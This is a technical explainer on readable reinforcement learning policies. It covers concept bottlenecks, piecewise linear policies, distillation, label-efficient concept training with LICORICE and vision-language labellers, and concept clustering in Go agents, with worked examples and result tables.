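# Concept bottlenecks and piecewise linear networks as readable policies for reinforcement learning agents

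## Reinforcement learning policies and what it means to read one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent learns a policy, a function that takes a description of the current situation and returns an action. In most current work, this function is a neural network with thousands or millions of weights, and a person cannot tell from reading them why the agent chose a particular action. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) name healthcare and finance as fields where this is a serious obstacle, because people there will hesitate to adopt a policy whose reasoning they cannot understand.

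Two lines of research try to build or analyse policies so that a person can follow them. One inserts a concept bottleneck, a layer of quantities with human names ("the door is open", "distance from paddle to ball"), and the policy chooses its action from these quantities alone. The other works with piecewise linear policies, which divide the possible situations into regions and apply one weighted sum in each, so a person can write out the exact formula behind a given action.

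### States, actions, rewards and values

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent receives a state s, picks an action a and gets a number called the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the new state becomes the policy's next input. This cycle is called the closed loop. Because of it, a wrong push on a moving machine changes the states the agent sees afterwards, whereas a mistake in labelling one photograph does not affect the next photograph.

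The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

A policy can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or it can give a probability to each action. Two functions measure how good it is. The value V(s) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a, even if the policy would have picked another, and follows the policy afterwards. The more Q differs between the actions in a state, the more reward the agent can expect to lose by choosing badly there.

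Many training algorithms learn such a value function alongside the policy. The policy is then the actor, and the learned estimate of V or Q is the critic, which serves to judge how well the actor's choices are turning out. Two algorithms of this sort recur in the literature on readable policies:

- PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, alternates between collecting fresh experience and improving the policy on it, and removes the incentive to move an action's probability far (more than 20%, say) from its old value in one update.
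- SAC, from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, reuses stored experience and maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, which keeps the agent exploring.

Only the actor chooses actions, so the critic can be opaque without making the policy harder to read, as Wabartha and Pineau (2024) point out in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*.

### Pole balancing, from numbers and from pixels

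CartPole is the field's most popular small example. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent must keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right. The problem goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson. The *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, a software library of standard test environments, documents the version that most researchers now use. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. All four start at random values within 0.05 of zero. Each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so a perfect score is 500.

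The value V is high when the pole is upright and nearly still, and close to zero when the pole is at 11 degrees and still falling, because the episode is about to end. When the pole leans moderately to the right, Q is higher for "right" than for "left", because pushing right brings the cart back under the pole.

Ye and colleagues use a harder version in which the agent receives rendered images of the cart instead of the four numbers. A single image shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but not how either is moving, so they work with the last four frames. The physics and the best possible score are the same as before, but the input is harder for a person to read because, unlike a pole angle of 0.05, the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing without the pixels around it.

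### Explaining a network afterwards, or building one that can be read

Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and separates two ways of making a policy interpretable. The first, usually called intrinsic, is to train a single policy whose form is already understandable, such as a set of rules, an equation or a decision tree (a series of yes/no tests on the state that ends in an action). The second, called post-hoc, is to keep the opaque policy and fit a simpler model that imitates it. He counts 54 works of the first type and 34 of the second. Post-hoc explanations also require a measure of fidelity, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines as how faithful the explanation is to what the model does.

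Fidelity is hard to secure because two functions can agree on nearly every input they receive and still use different information. Suppose a CartPole network responds to the pole's angle, and in ordinary play the cart drifts in the direction the pole leans. An imitation that uses only the cart's velocity could then match the network for thousands of steps. It would be a wrong explanation of each action, and its predictions would fail once somebody nudged the cart.

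Courts across the United States use COMPAS, a proprietary tool, to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of it, found that race was an important variable in the approximation, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race beyond what age and criminal history explain. The approximation could not settle whether it did, and Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the inference faulty. They add that the tool's actual dependence on race remains unclear.

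In reinforcement learning, the best-documented problem concerns saliency maps, heat maps that highlight the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive. For an agent trained on the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, these maps highlight the area around a gap in the wall. This was popularly taken to mean that such agents learn to aim at tunnels. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested that interpretation by mirroring the brick pattern, and then by mirroring the ball and the paddle as well. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the highlighting should have followed the gap to its new place, but it did not. The paper also reviewed 90 others and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, only three of which had been supported by more direct experimental evidence. Its own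 case studies cover two games and one training algorithm, so they do not prove that saliency maps always mislead, but they do show that a plausible interpretation of a map still needs to be tested.

However, an explanation produced after training can be exact. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, take an ordinary trained ReLU network and extract rules directly from the linear formulas it computes. Those rules describe the network's own arithmetic, so they avoid the mismatch between a network and a model that imitates it. Exactness matters more for trust in an explanation than whether the explanation came before or after training.

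### Distillation

Readable policies often start from unreadable ones. Distillation means training a simpler model, the student, to imitate a policy that has already learned the task, the expert. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, produced roughly 40,000 students in this way, among them linear rules, decision trees and small neural networks. The procedure runs as follows:

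1. Run the expert in the environment and record each state together with the expert's action.
2. Fit the student to these pairs, as in ordinary supervised learning.
3. Run the student, and record what the expert would have done in the states that the student reaches.
4. Add the new pairs to the data, fit the student again, and repeat.

Stopping after the second step gives behaviour cloning, which worked worse than the full loop, called DAgger. Kohler and colleagues suggest that the closed loop is probably the cause. A student that has seen only the expert's states has no guidance once a small error takes it to a state the expert never visited. In CartPole, for example, a student that has seen only near-vertical poles has never been shown how to right a tilted one.

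A distilled model's value as an explanation depends on which policy chooses the agent's actions. If engineers keep running the original network and use the distilled student only to describe it, the description is false wherever the two disagree. If they run the student instead, the agent follows the student's rules, and disagreement with the original network matters only to the extent that it lowers reward. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) describes this second approach as a common way to produce policies with concept bottlenecks.

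### Two designs in two formulas

A concept bottleneck splits the policy into two functions:

action = f(g(state))

The concept predictor g turns the state into concept values, which are the only input to the action head f. In the pixel version of CartPole, Ye and colleagues use g to compute the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity from the images, and f chooses the push from those four values. Training such a policy requires labelled examples of the concepts as well as reward. According to Raman and colleagues, this split lets people trace a poor decision to a wrong concept value and replace that value while the agent runs.

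A piecewise linear policy divides the states into regions and uses one linear formula in each:

action = W_r · state + b_r  in region r

Here W_r holds the weights for region r, and b_r is a constant. If the action is a continuous quantity such as a motor's torque, the formula gives it directly. If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the formula gives a score for each, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. Networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z), are automatically piecewise linear because each unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged.

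The simplest case has a single region. Kohler and colleagues print such a policy for MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With x for position and v for velocity, the scores are:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the valley floor, at x = −0.5, a car rolling right at v = 0.03 gets scores of −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the rule pushes it right. If the velocity is reversed, the scores become 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so the rule pushes it left. A reader can work out by hand that the rule pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

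The bottleneck makes a policy's quantities readable and the linear formula makes its calculation readable, but a policy can have either property without the other. In the policy that Ye and colleagues built, f is a neural network with two layers of 64 units, which for CartPole comes to about 4,600 weights. A reader learns that the decision depended on the pole's angle and three other numbers, but not how. Conversely, a ReLU network that takes pixels as input has an exact linear formula for every image, but the formula has a separate coefficient for each pixel, so a reader can see all the arithmetic and still learn very little from it. Wabartha and Pineau accept this limit and restrict their experiments to robots whose inputs are already physical variables, such as joint positions.

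### What to ask of a readable policy

Someone has to check that a concept's name matches what its value represents. A value labeled "pole angle" is a predictor's output and may be inaccurate. It may also carry information beyond what its name describes, which the action head has learned to use, a problem known as leakage. Even when the concepts are accurate, reading the policy can reveal a rule that nobody wanted. For example, some agents for the video game Pong had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

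Length is a separate matter. Kohler and colleagues adopt machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton's notion of simulatability, which is how easily a person could reproduce the policy's computation. This can be judged for a single action or for the whole policy. A deep decision tree is hard to read in full, but working out one action is easy because each decision follows only one path. To compare policies without human test subjects, Kohler and colleagues rewrite each one as a plain sequence of operations, then measure its size in bytes and the time it takes to compute an action. These measurements are useful stand-ins for effort, but they don't show whether the variables mean anything. A policy in a readable format can still be long. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, observe that rules extracted by researchers from trained policies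 often remain too complex for people to understand, so they prune the rules.

If a policy has several rules, a reader also needs to know why it switches between them. For example, a CartPole policy could have one linear controller for centring the cart and another for rescuing a falling pole. A reader could have the coefficients of both and a log of which one was active, and still not know why the rescue controller took over when it did. Wabartha and Pineau list the transparency of this choice as a separate requirement from the transparency of each controller. They say their architecture does not meet it, because a neural network makes the choice.

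Making a policy readable can reduce the reward it earns. Rudin and colleagues argue that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that readable models often become more accurate because people can find and fix their faults. Much of their evidence comes from prediction, where a model's errors do not change its next input. Results in control are more mixed. Kohler and colleagues distilled experts into student policies that almost always matched them on simple tasks like CartPole, but on average earned less reward on simulated robots and Atari games. Small neural networks tended to earn more on the simple tasks, while decision trees tended to do better on Atari games that supplied object positions instead of pixels. No type of policy gave the best balance of reward and readability on every task, so anyone who wants a readable policy has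 to measure its reward on the task at hand.

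## How a concept bottleneck policy is built and trained

### The supervised model

Concept bottlenecks came to reinforcement learning from image recognition. By 2009 researchers had built systems that predicted human-named attributes of a face or an animal, then classified the image from those attributes alone. Neural networks that went straight from pixels to labels soon became more accurate, but in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with deep networks. Each of their training examples has an input x, such as a knee x-ray; k concept values c, such as the size of a bone spur or the narrowing of the joint space; and a target y, such as the severity of arthritis. They convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to k units, one per concept, and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. The network up to and including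 that layer is the concept predictor g, the rest is the output predictor f, and the model's answer is f(g(x)).

They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent.** g learns to predict the concepts from x, while f learns to predict y from the true concept values. The two meet only after training, when f has to work with g's predictions.
- **Sequential.** g learns first, in the same way, and f then learns from g's predictions.
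- **Joint.** Both learn at once by minimising the error in y plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ is a number that the designer sets.

Independent training trains f on clean inputs, but f receives noisy ones afterwards. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), this method stays closest to the concepts' human meaning but tends to predict worse because of the mismatch. Sequential training removes the mismatch, and it doesn't use errors in y to update g, so those errors cannot push extra information into the concept values. Joint training does use them to update g, which can improve the predictions but can also make the concepts match their names less closely.

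Koh and colleagues tested all three on 36,369 knee x-rays with 10 concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The x-ray figures below are root-mean-square errors, and the arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3.

| Training | X-ray grade error | Bird species error | X-ray concept error | Bird attribute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
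| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

An ordinary network has no concept layer, so the researchers measured its concept errors by fitting linear formulas to its hidden units after training. These errors are clearly higher than those of a concept bottleneck network, which is a reason to build the concepts in from the start.

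The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. On the birds, every bottleneck lost some accuracy, but joint training recovered most of it.

Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified case, in which the concepts are noisy linear functions of the input and the target is a noisy linear function of the concepts. They compared the excess error of an independent bottleneck with that of an ordinary linear model, and found that with very many training examples

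excess error with bottleneck / excess error without ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here d is the number of inputs, σ_C² is the variance of the noise in the concepts, and σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the target. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and σ_C² a tenth of σ_Y², the bound is 0.11/1.1, or 0.1. With as many concepts as inputs, the bound is 1, so it does not guarantee any advantage. A bottleneck should therefore help most when a few concepts, measured with little noise, summarise a large input.

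### From a classifier to a policy

In a policy, the state s replaces the input x and the action replaces the target y. The function g maps the state to k concept values, and the action head f computes the action from those values alone.

That last condition makes the layer a bottleneck. A network can also predict concepts on a side branch while computing its answer from other hidden units. Koh and colleagues trained such a network on the birds, and its error of 16.2% was lower than any in the table. But changing its concept outputs does not change its answer, so those outputs do not explain the answer.

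Training changes more than the architecture does, because reinforcement learning supplies no correct action to copy, so the action head has to learn from reward. In the sequential version, engineers record some play, train g on labelled states from it, and then train f on g's outputs with an algorithm such as PPO. Raman and colleagues used this method, with 50,000 steps of play and 25 passes over the data. Their predictors reached at least 95% accuracy on every concept in Pong, Boxing and the grid world MiniGrid, and at least 85% on the velocity concepts in CartPole, which were harder to predict. Raman and colleagues passed g's raw scores to f instead of rounding each one to yes or no, so f also received the predictor's degree of confidence.

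As in behaviour cloning, the agent's actions affect which states it sees, so as f improves, the agent reaches states missing from the recorded play, where g may be inaccurate. Joint training keeps correcting g on the states that the current policy visits, but it needs concept labels throughout training, which are free from a simulator but not from human labellers.

Designers must also choose the critic's input. An opaque critic doesn't make the policy harder to read, so the critic need not use the bottleneck. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless feed both the action head and the critic from the concept layer. Such a critic must give the same value to any two states with the same concept values, even if one of them is about to end in failure, and its errors also train g. A separate critic that takes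 the full state as input avoids both effects, and engineers can discard it after training.

### One decision worked through

Suppose an agent in a grid world has to find a key, open a door and walk through. The state is an image in which the agent stands one cell from the closed door with the key in hand. From the image, g computes three concepts:

- holding the key: 0.9
- door open: 0.1
- distance to the door: 1.2 cells

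The first two are probabilities. The action head is linear, with weights invented for this example:

- walk forward: 3·open + 0.5·distance − 1
- open the door: 2·key − 3·open − distance + 1
- look for the key: −3·key − open + 2

The scores are −0.1, 1.3 and −0.8, so the agent opens the door. During training, a policy trained with PPO would usually turn these scores into probabilities (18%, 73% and 9%) and sample its action from them.

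If we replace the value for "door open" with 1 and leave the other two values alone, the scores become 2.6, −1.4 and −1.7, and the agent walks forward. This raises the concept's value by 0.9. Its weight is 3 for walking and −3 for opening, so the walking score rises by 2.7 and the opening score falls by 2.7.

In this example, once the door is open, g should return a higher value for the second concept when it processes the next image. If g keeps returning 0.1, the agent will keep trying to open the door, because the action head receives no other information from the image.

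### The joint loss

In 2022, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, brought concept bottlenecks to teams of reinforcement learning agents. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, sets out the training in detail. The loss is

L = L_RL + λ·L_C

L_RL is the loss of the chosen reinforcement learning algorithm, which in this case was PPO. L_C is the sum of the prediction errors of all the concepts, using squared error for continuous concepts and cross-entropy for yes/no concepts and those with several categories. The cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability that g gave to the correct answer.

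In the door example, the true values are 1, 0 and 1 cell. The first two concepts each contribute −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the distance contributes 0.2², or 0.04, so L_C is 0.25. At λ = 0.1 this adds 0.025 to the total loss, and at λ = 10 it adds 2.5.

For discrete concepts, Zabounidis and colleagues use focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy designed for rare categories. Without a correction like this, a predictor can score well on a rare concept by always predicting that it is absent.

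L_C changes only g, because f comes after the concept values and has no influence on them. L_RL changes f and, by backpropagation through f, also g. Grupen deliberately keeps the concept error out of the reward, because an agent that lost reward for every wrong concept would learn to avoid situations where the concepts are hard to predict, even when the task required entering them.

If λ is too small, the concept layer becomes an ordinary hidden layer with labels attached. The policy may earn excellent reward, but nothing limits leakage. Koh and colleagues saw early signs of this in an x-ray model trained with λ = 0.01. Its concepts had drifted far enough that replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones made its final predictions slightly worse.

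If λ, which scales the concept loss, is too large, the agent doesn't learn its task. Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of λ from 0.01 to 10. Up to 0.5, they earned as much reward as policies trained without the concept loss, and above 0.75 they earned less. At 5 and above, reward fell to zero in every environment except the easiest kitchen. He attributes this to the concept term dominating the gradient, the direction in which training moves the network's weights, so that reward has too little influence on learning.

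The collapse is surprising because Koh and colleagues treat sequential training as the limit of joint training for very large λ, and sequential training works. In the easy kitchen, Grupen's sequential version, in which errors from the action head could not reach g, did about as well as the joint one. The problem therefore seems to come from optimising both terms in a single step. A plausible cause is that such training caps the size of the whole gradient, so when the concept part is very large, the cap also shrinks f's share of the update.

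No single value of λ works in every case. Zabounidis and colleagues used 10, but most of Grupen's policies learned nothing at that value. Units alone can account for differences this large. If a cell in the door example is a metre wide, recording distance in centimetres instead of cells raises the same error's contribution to the loss from 0.04 to 400. Designers have to put their concepts on comparable scales first, then check both the reward and each concept's accuracy at several values of λ.

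### Kitchens, rivers and flags

Grupen and his co-authors tested their policies in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments. In Collaborative Cooking, a team gathers tomatoes, cooks soup and delivers it. In Clean Up, agents earn reward by harvesting fruit, which grows only if an agent cleans a nearby river. In Capture the Flag, two teams of two compete. Each agent sees its own position, its orientation and an image of the 5 × 5 grid of cells around it.

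The concepts are things a spectator might note about the game. In all three games, they include the position and orientation of every agent. Cooking adds what each agent is carrying, the number of tomatoes in the pot and how far the soup has cooked. Clean Up adds the nearest pollution and the nearest apple, and Capture the Flag adds where the flags are and who holds them.

As the results for λ showed, these policies could match PPO in all three games. Grupen's baseline is the same network, including the narrow layer, trained without the concept loss. The result therefore shows that giving the layer human meanings did not reduce reward, but it does not show whether the narrow layer itself did. *Prism* (2026) adds a bottleneck to agents that play the board game Go, and for PPO the difference in performance was within the noise. Its concepts are numbered rather than named, so it tests the narrow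 layer without the human meanings.

The bottleneck made it possible to see how a team earned its reward. The researchers overwrote chosen concept values during play and measured how much reward the team lost. In one kitchen with ingredients and tools on both sides, some pairs divided the work, with one agent fetching tomatoes and the other handling the dishes. In other pairs, each agent cooked separately on its own side. Both arrangements delivered soup, but when the agents' concepts about each other were overwritten, performance collapsed only in the pairs that divided the work. In a kitchen where the agents had to pass items across a counter that neither could cross, every policy failed under the same intervention.

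In the cooperating pairs, the only concept about the teammate that mattered was its orientation. When Grupen trained new policies without that concept, they relied instead on whether the teammate was carrying soup. He takes this as a sign of brittleness, and as one reason such agents often fail with unfamiliar partners.

The same method identified agents that contributed nothing, since a team loses no reward when an idle member loses track of itself. In Capture the Flag, it distinguished a defender, which depended on its own flag and one opponent, from an attacker, which depended on both flags and all the other players. Recordings of the games confirmed the two roles. In Clean Up, one agent relied on another to clean the river, and it collided with a third agent whenever it lost track of the cleaner or the pollution. The rewards of the two agents that collided rose and fell together, which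 made them look as if they were coordinating.

### Robots playing tag

Zabounidis and colleagues chose a game in which one team of robots tries to reach a goal and the other defends it. Any robot can remove an opponent by tagging it at close range while facing it. Only the defenders learn, while the attackers follow fixed scripts that have them sweep along the left side, sweep along the right, or move at random.

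The policy must predict five kinds of concept:

- **Range:** whether an opponent is close enough to tag and in front of the robot
- **Strategy:** which of the three scripts the attackers are following
- **Target:** which opponent to pursue
- **Orientation:** the angle to each opponent
- **Position:** the distance to each opponent

A defender that always chased the nearest attacker could switch back and forth between two that were equally close, so the Target label stays on one opponent until somebody tags it. A recurrent layer before the concepts carries information from one time step to the next, so g can use what happened earlier.

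In simulation, the defenders with a full bottleneck won far more often than those without concepts:

| Robots per team | With concept bottleneck | Without concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 19% |
| 3 | 74% | 16% |
| 5 | 78% | 31% |

A variant with only three kinds of concept and an extra channel for unnamed information won between 32% and 55% of games. The full bottleneck's advantage was statistically significant at every team size, although each figure comes from two training runs.

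These results do not show that bottlenecks in general make agents stronger, because the defenders with concepts were trained on expert labels that the others never received. A network trained on the same labels through a side branch might have improved too. The labels also largely specified what matters in this game. The raw observations were already positions, velocities and orientations, so g did not have to process images, and the concepts were mostly those same numbers expressed from each defender's point of view.

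Retraining with fewer concepts showed that Orientation and Position mattered most. With only those two, teams of two won 80% of their games and teams of three won 72%, nearly as many as with all five concepts. Without them, the win rates fell to 23% and 27%. Strategy added little to the score but did affect how the team moved. When the researchers set it to "left" or "right", the whole defence shifted to that side to intercept. Forcing both defenders onto the same Target lowered their win rate, which suggests that the team did better when its members divided the opponents between them.

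### When the environment changes

A bottleneck might also help an agent cope with change, if the concepts stay valid while other details shift. Koh and colleagues found this effect in image recognition. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, trained on those pictures, and then shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified between 48% and 50%. Many species share an attribute such as wing colour, so g was trained on each attribute against many backgrounds and relied less on the background. They caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on the type of change.

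A bottleneck protects the action head from a change only if the concept predictor, g, stays accurate after it. When Zabounidis and colleagues moved the two-robot tag policy from the simulator to real machines, its win rate fell from 83% to 25% over 20 games. The real robots moved differently, and g's errors rose from 7% to 53% on Strategy and from 20% to 92% on Target. The birds' attributes, by contrast, had remained fairly easy to predict after the shuffle, with errors of about 7%. The robot policy without concepts won 35% of its games, but it did so by driving in circles and tagging constantly, whatever the opponents did.

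*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) studied agents that can keep learning after their environment changes. Retraining for a new task normally adjusts weights throughout a network, including those that hold knowledge the new task still needs. A drone that has learned to follow cars may forget about roads while it learns to follow other drones, and must relearn them if its next job involves roads. Balloch proposed that named concepts, each with its own place in the network, would be easier to preserve.

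One design puts the bottleneck inside a world model, a network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. The policy is trained on these predictions as well as in the environment. Each concept has two vectors, one for "true" and one for "false", and the model blends them according to the probability that the concept holds. Another vector holds information that the concepts leave out. Besides the concept loss, a second loss term penalises overlap between the known concepts and this remaining information.

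The test used a simulated robot arm that picks up objects and puts them in a given place. The concepts mainly recorded which objects were in the scene. After training on demonstrations of 90 tasks, the model predicted these concepts with a mean accuracy of 91.9%, even though many objects were small or partly hidden. Balloch then trained agents on one task, altered the task, and compared how quickly they adapted with and without concept labels, using the same architecture in both cases.

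The agents with concept labels adapted better when the arm had to grasp a different object, and when a new obstacle blocked its path or an old one disappeared. They had no advantage when only the starting position of the object or the arm changed. This fits the concepts used, which covered whether an object was present but not where it was. The internal vectors for the concepts also changed less during retraining in the agents with labels, which supports the idea that these agents kept more of their earlier knowledge.

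Balloch reports the comparison in words and in learning curves averaged over all tasks, so the size of the benefit for each kind of change is unclear. His agents are also harder to read than the policies described so far, because their action head receives whole vectors and the unnamed remainder. A person who knows every concept value still does not know the action head's full input.

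## Where the concepts come from

To train the concept predictor g, someone has to label many states with the correct concept values. In image recognition this only has to be done once, because later models can train on the same labelled photographs. But a reinforcement learning agent reaches new states as its policy improves, so g keeps needing new labels.

Joint training needs labels throughout. In the five environments that Ye and colleagues used to test LICORICE, it needed between 1 million and 15 million. If a person took five seconds to label each state, a million labels would take about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, and 15 million would take ten years.

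Labelling one batch of recorded play, as in sequential training, takes far less work but misses the states that only a better policy reaches. An untrained CartPole policy, for example, drops the pole almost at once, so it rarely reaches states where the cart is near the end of the track and the pole is still upright. Successive states are also nearly identical, so labelling a hundred consecutive frames improves g little more than labelling two or three.

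### Spending a small budget of labels

LICORICE, which Ye and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, deals with both problems by repeating sequential training in rounds, with a fixed total number of labels. Each round has six steps:

1. Set aside this round's share of the labels.
2. Run the current policy and keep each state it visits with a fixed probability p, until the pool of unlabelled states is larger than the round's share.
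3. Train several separate concept predictors, together called an ensemble, on the labels collected so far.
4. Score every state in the pool by how much the ensemble's predictions disagree, and ask the labeller for the concept values of the highest-scoring states. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the round's labels run out.
5. Train g on all the labels from this round and earlier ones.
6. Hold g fixed and train the action head f on reward with PPO. The improved policy collects the pool for the next round.

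Randomly accepting states in step 2 thins out near-duplicates. At p = 0.1, the states in the pool are ten time steps apart on average. Without this spacing, step 4 would waste labels, because when the ensemble's members disagree about one frame, they disagree almost as much about the frames on either side, and all of these would be sent to the labeller together.

Disagreement needs a different formula for each type of concept. For a concept with categories, such as "door open", a standard measure is the entropy of the votes:

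disagreement = −Σ (n_v / N) · ln(n_v / N)

Here N is the number of predictors in the ensemble, n_v is the number that predict the value v, and the sum runs over the values that get at least one vote. If all five predictors answer "closed", the result is 0. If four answer "closed" and one "open", it is 0.50, and a three-to-two split gives 0.67. For a numerical concept, such as the pole's angle, the usual measure is the variance of the predictions:

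disagreement = Σ (ĉ_i − c̄)² / (N − 1)

where ĉ_i is the prediction of predictor i and c̄ is the average of all N.

An ensemble's predictors can also agree on a wrong answer. If no labelled state has shown an open door, all five predictors may classify the first open door as "closed", and the state will get a score of 0. Collecting a new pool in every round does not fix this problem.

The five environments were CartPole from pixels, two grid worlds (one with a locked door and a key, one with moving obstacles), and the Atari games Pong and Boxing. The budgets ran from 300 to 5,000 labels, with 500 or fewer in the first three environments. Ye and colleagues found that these budgets were enough to match the reward of policies trained without a label limit. Joint training used at least 200 times as many labels as the largest budget.

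They also removed the rounds, the random acceptance and the ensemble one at a time. All three contributed, and which contributed most depended on the environment. This would make sense if the environments differ in how similar the states a trained agent visits are to those a beginner visits. In CartPole they are very different, so later rounds can add a lot. In a small grid world, an agent that moves at random may see most of the situations that matter.

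The action head keeps training after the labels run out, and nothing then checks g on the states that the final policy reaches. Anyone using the method on a real machine would do well to save some of the label budget to test g on those states.

### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model can answer questions about images, so it could replace the human labeller. Ye and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In the two grid worlds, the resulting policies earned 83% and 88% of the maximum reward. In CartPole, Pong and Boxing, they earned less than 25%.

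The difference probably comes from the kind of question. In a grid world, most concepts are about which cell an object occupies or whether a door is open. The other three environments require measurements, such as how fast a pole is turning or how far a ball is from a paddle. GPT-4o is several generations old, so its low scores are weak evidence about what a current model could do.

Reward is also an incomplete test of a labeller, because f learns from whatever values g gives it. If the labelling model always swaps "open" and "closed", g learns the same error, and f learns to walk forward when the value for "open" is low. The agent then earns full reward even though every explanation of its behaviour is false. Detecting this requires people to label a sample of the same states, so that their labels can be compared with the model's.

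*ConceptTree* (2026), which concerns robots that handle objects, gives the model a larger role. A language model proposes the list of concepts from a description of the task. A vision-language model such as GPT-5.1 then judges whether each concept holds in each observation. The researchers store these judgments as a row of zeros and ones with the observation and an action to imitate, and they train both the concept predictor and the decision-making part on these records. Yes/no questions avoid the measurements that probably caused GPT-4o to fail, but the resulting concepts leave those measurements out. For example, "the gripper is near the cup" can be true at both one centimetre and five, and a policy may have to distinguish these distances to close the gripper at the right moment.

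No person is involved in this procedure until someone reads the result. The names are ordinary English, so they look understandable, but two models determine what "near" means. An engineer who assumes a different cutoff will misread the policy in borderline cases, where the action is most likely to change.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, assume that a vision-language model's labels will contain mistakes. Their method turns a written description of the task into visual concepts about the objects in it. The policy learns to reconstruct these concepts as a side task rather than receiving them as input. The agent earns a bonus when the reconstruction is accurate, which draws it towards the objects that matter. The method worked on five simulated manipulation tasks, even when the researchers deliberately added errors to the concepts, and a real robot arm succeeded in 80% of its attempts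 at one task.

The bonus goes against Grupen's advice to keep concept accuracy out of the reward. Mao and colleagues use it to steer the agent because their main problem is that the agent never goes near the relevant object. Their tolerance for bad labels also makes the policy harder to read. The concepts sit on a side branch, as in the bird classifier that Koh and colleagues built for comparison, so they do not explain the action.

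### Clusters of states in Go

An algorithm can also find the concepts in a network that has already learned the task. In *Prism*, Thomas Pravetz does this for agents that play Go on a 7 × 7 board. He starts with an ordinary agent, whose network turns each board position into a list of 128 numbers. He records these lists during play and sorts them into 64 groups with K-means, which places 64 centres and assigns each list to the nearest one. He then trains a new action head that receives only the group's number.

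This policy is about as readable in form as a policy can be. It amounts to a table with 64 rows, each scoring all 50 possible moves. But the rows are identified only by number, so a person who learns that the agent chose its move because the position belonged to cluster 16 has learned almost nothing.

Pravetz ran two experiments to show that the clusters drive the agent's decisions. In the first, he took 500 positions and replaced each one's assigned cluster with five others in turn, for a total of 2,500 overrides. The agent chose a different move in 69.4% of them. In some positions the overrides rarely changed the move, and he suggests that these positions leave the agent few sensible moves.

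The 69.4% figure measures only how much the rows of the table differ. The cluster number is the action head's only input, so changing it must change the move unless the two rows favour the same one. A table built on meaningless clusters could score just as high if training had given the clusters different moves.

The second experiment measured how much each cluster matters for winning. Pravetz replaced the agent's move with a random legal one whenever the position fell in a chosen cluster, and ran 500 games per cluster against GnuGo, an open-source Go program. The unaltered agent won every game.

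| Cluster | Share of positions | Win rate with random moves in that cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| 47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| 29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| 6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

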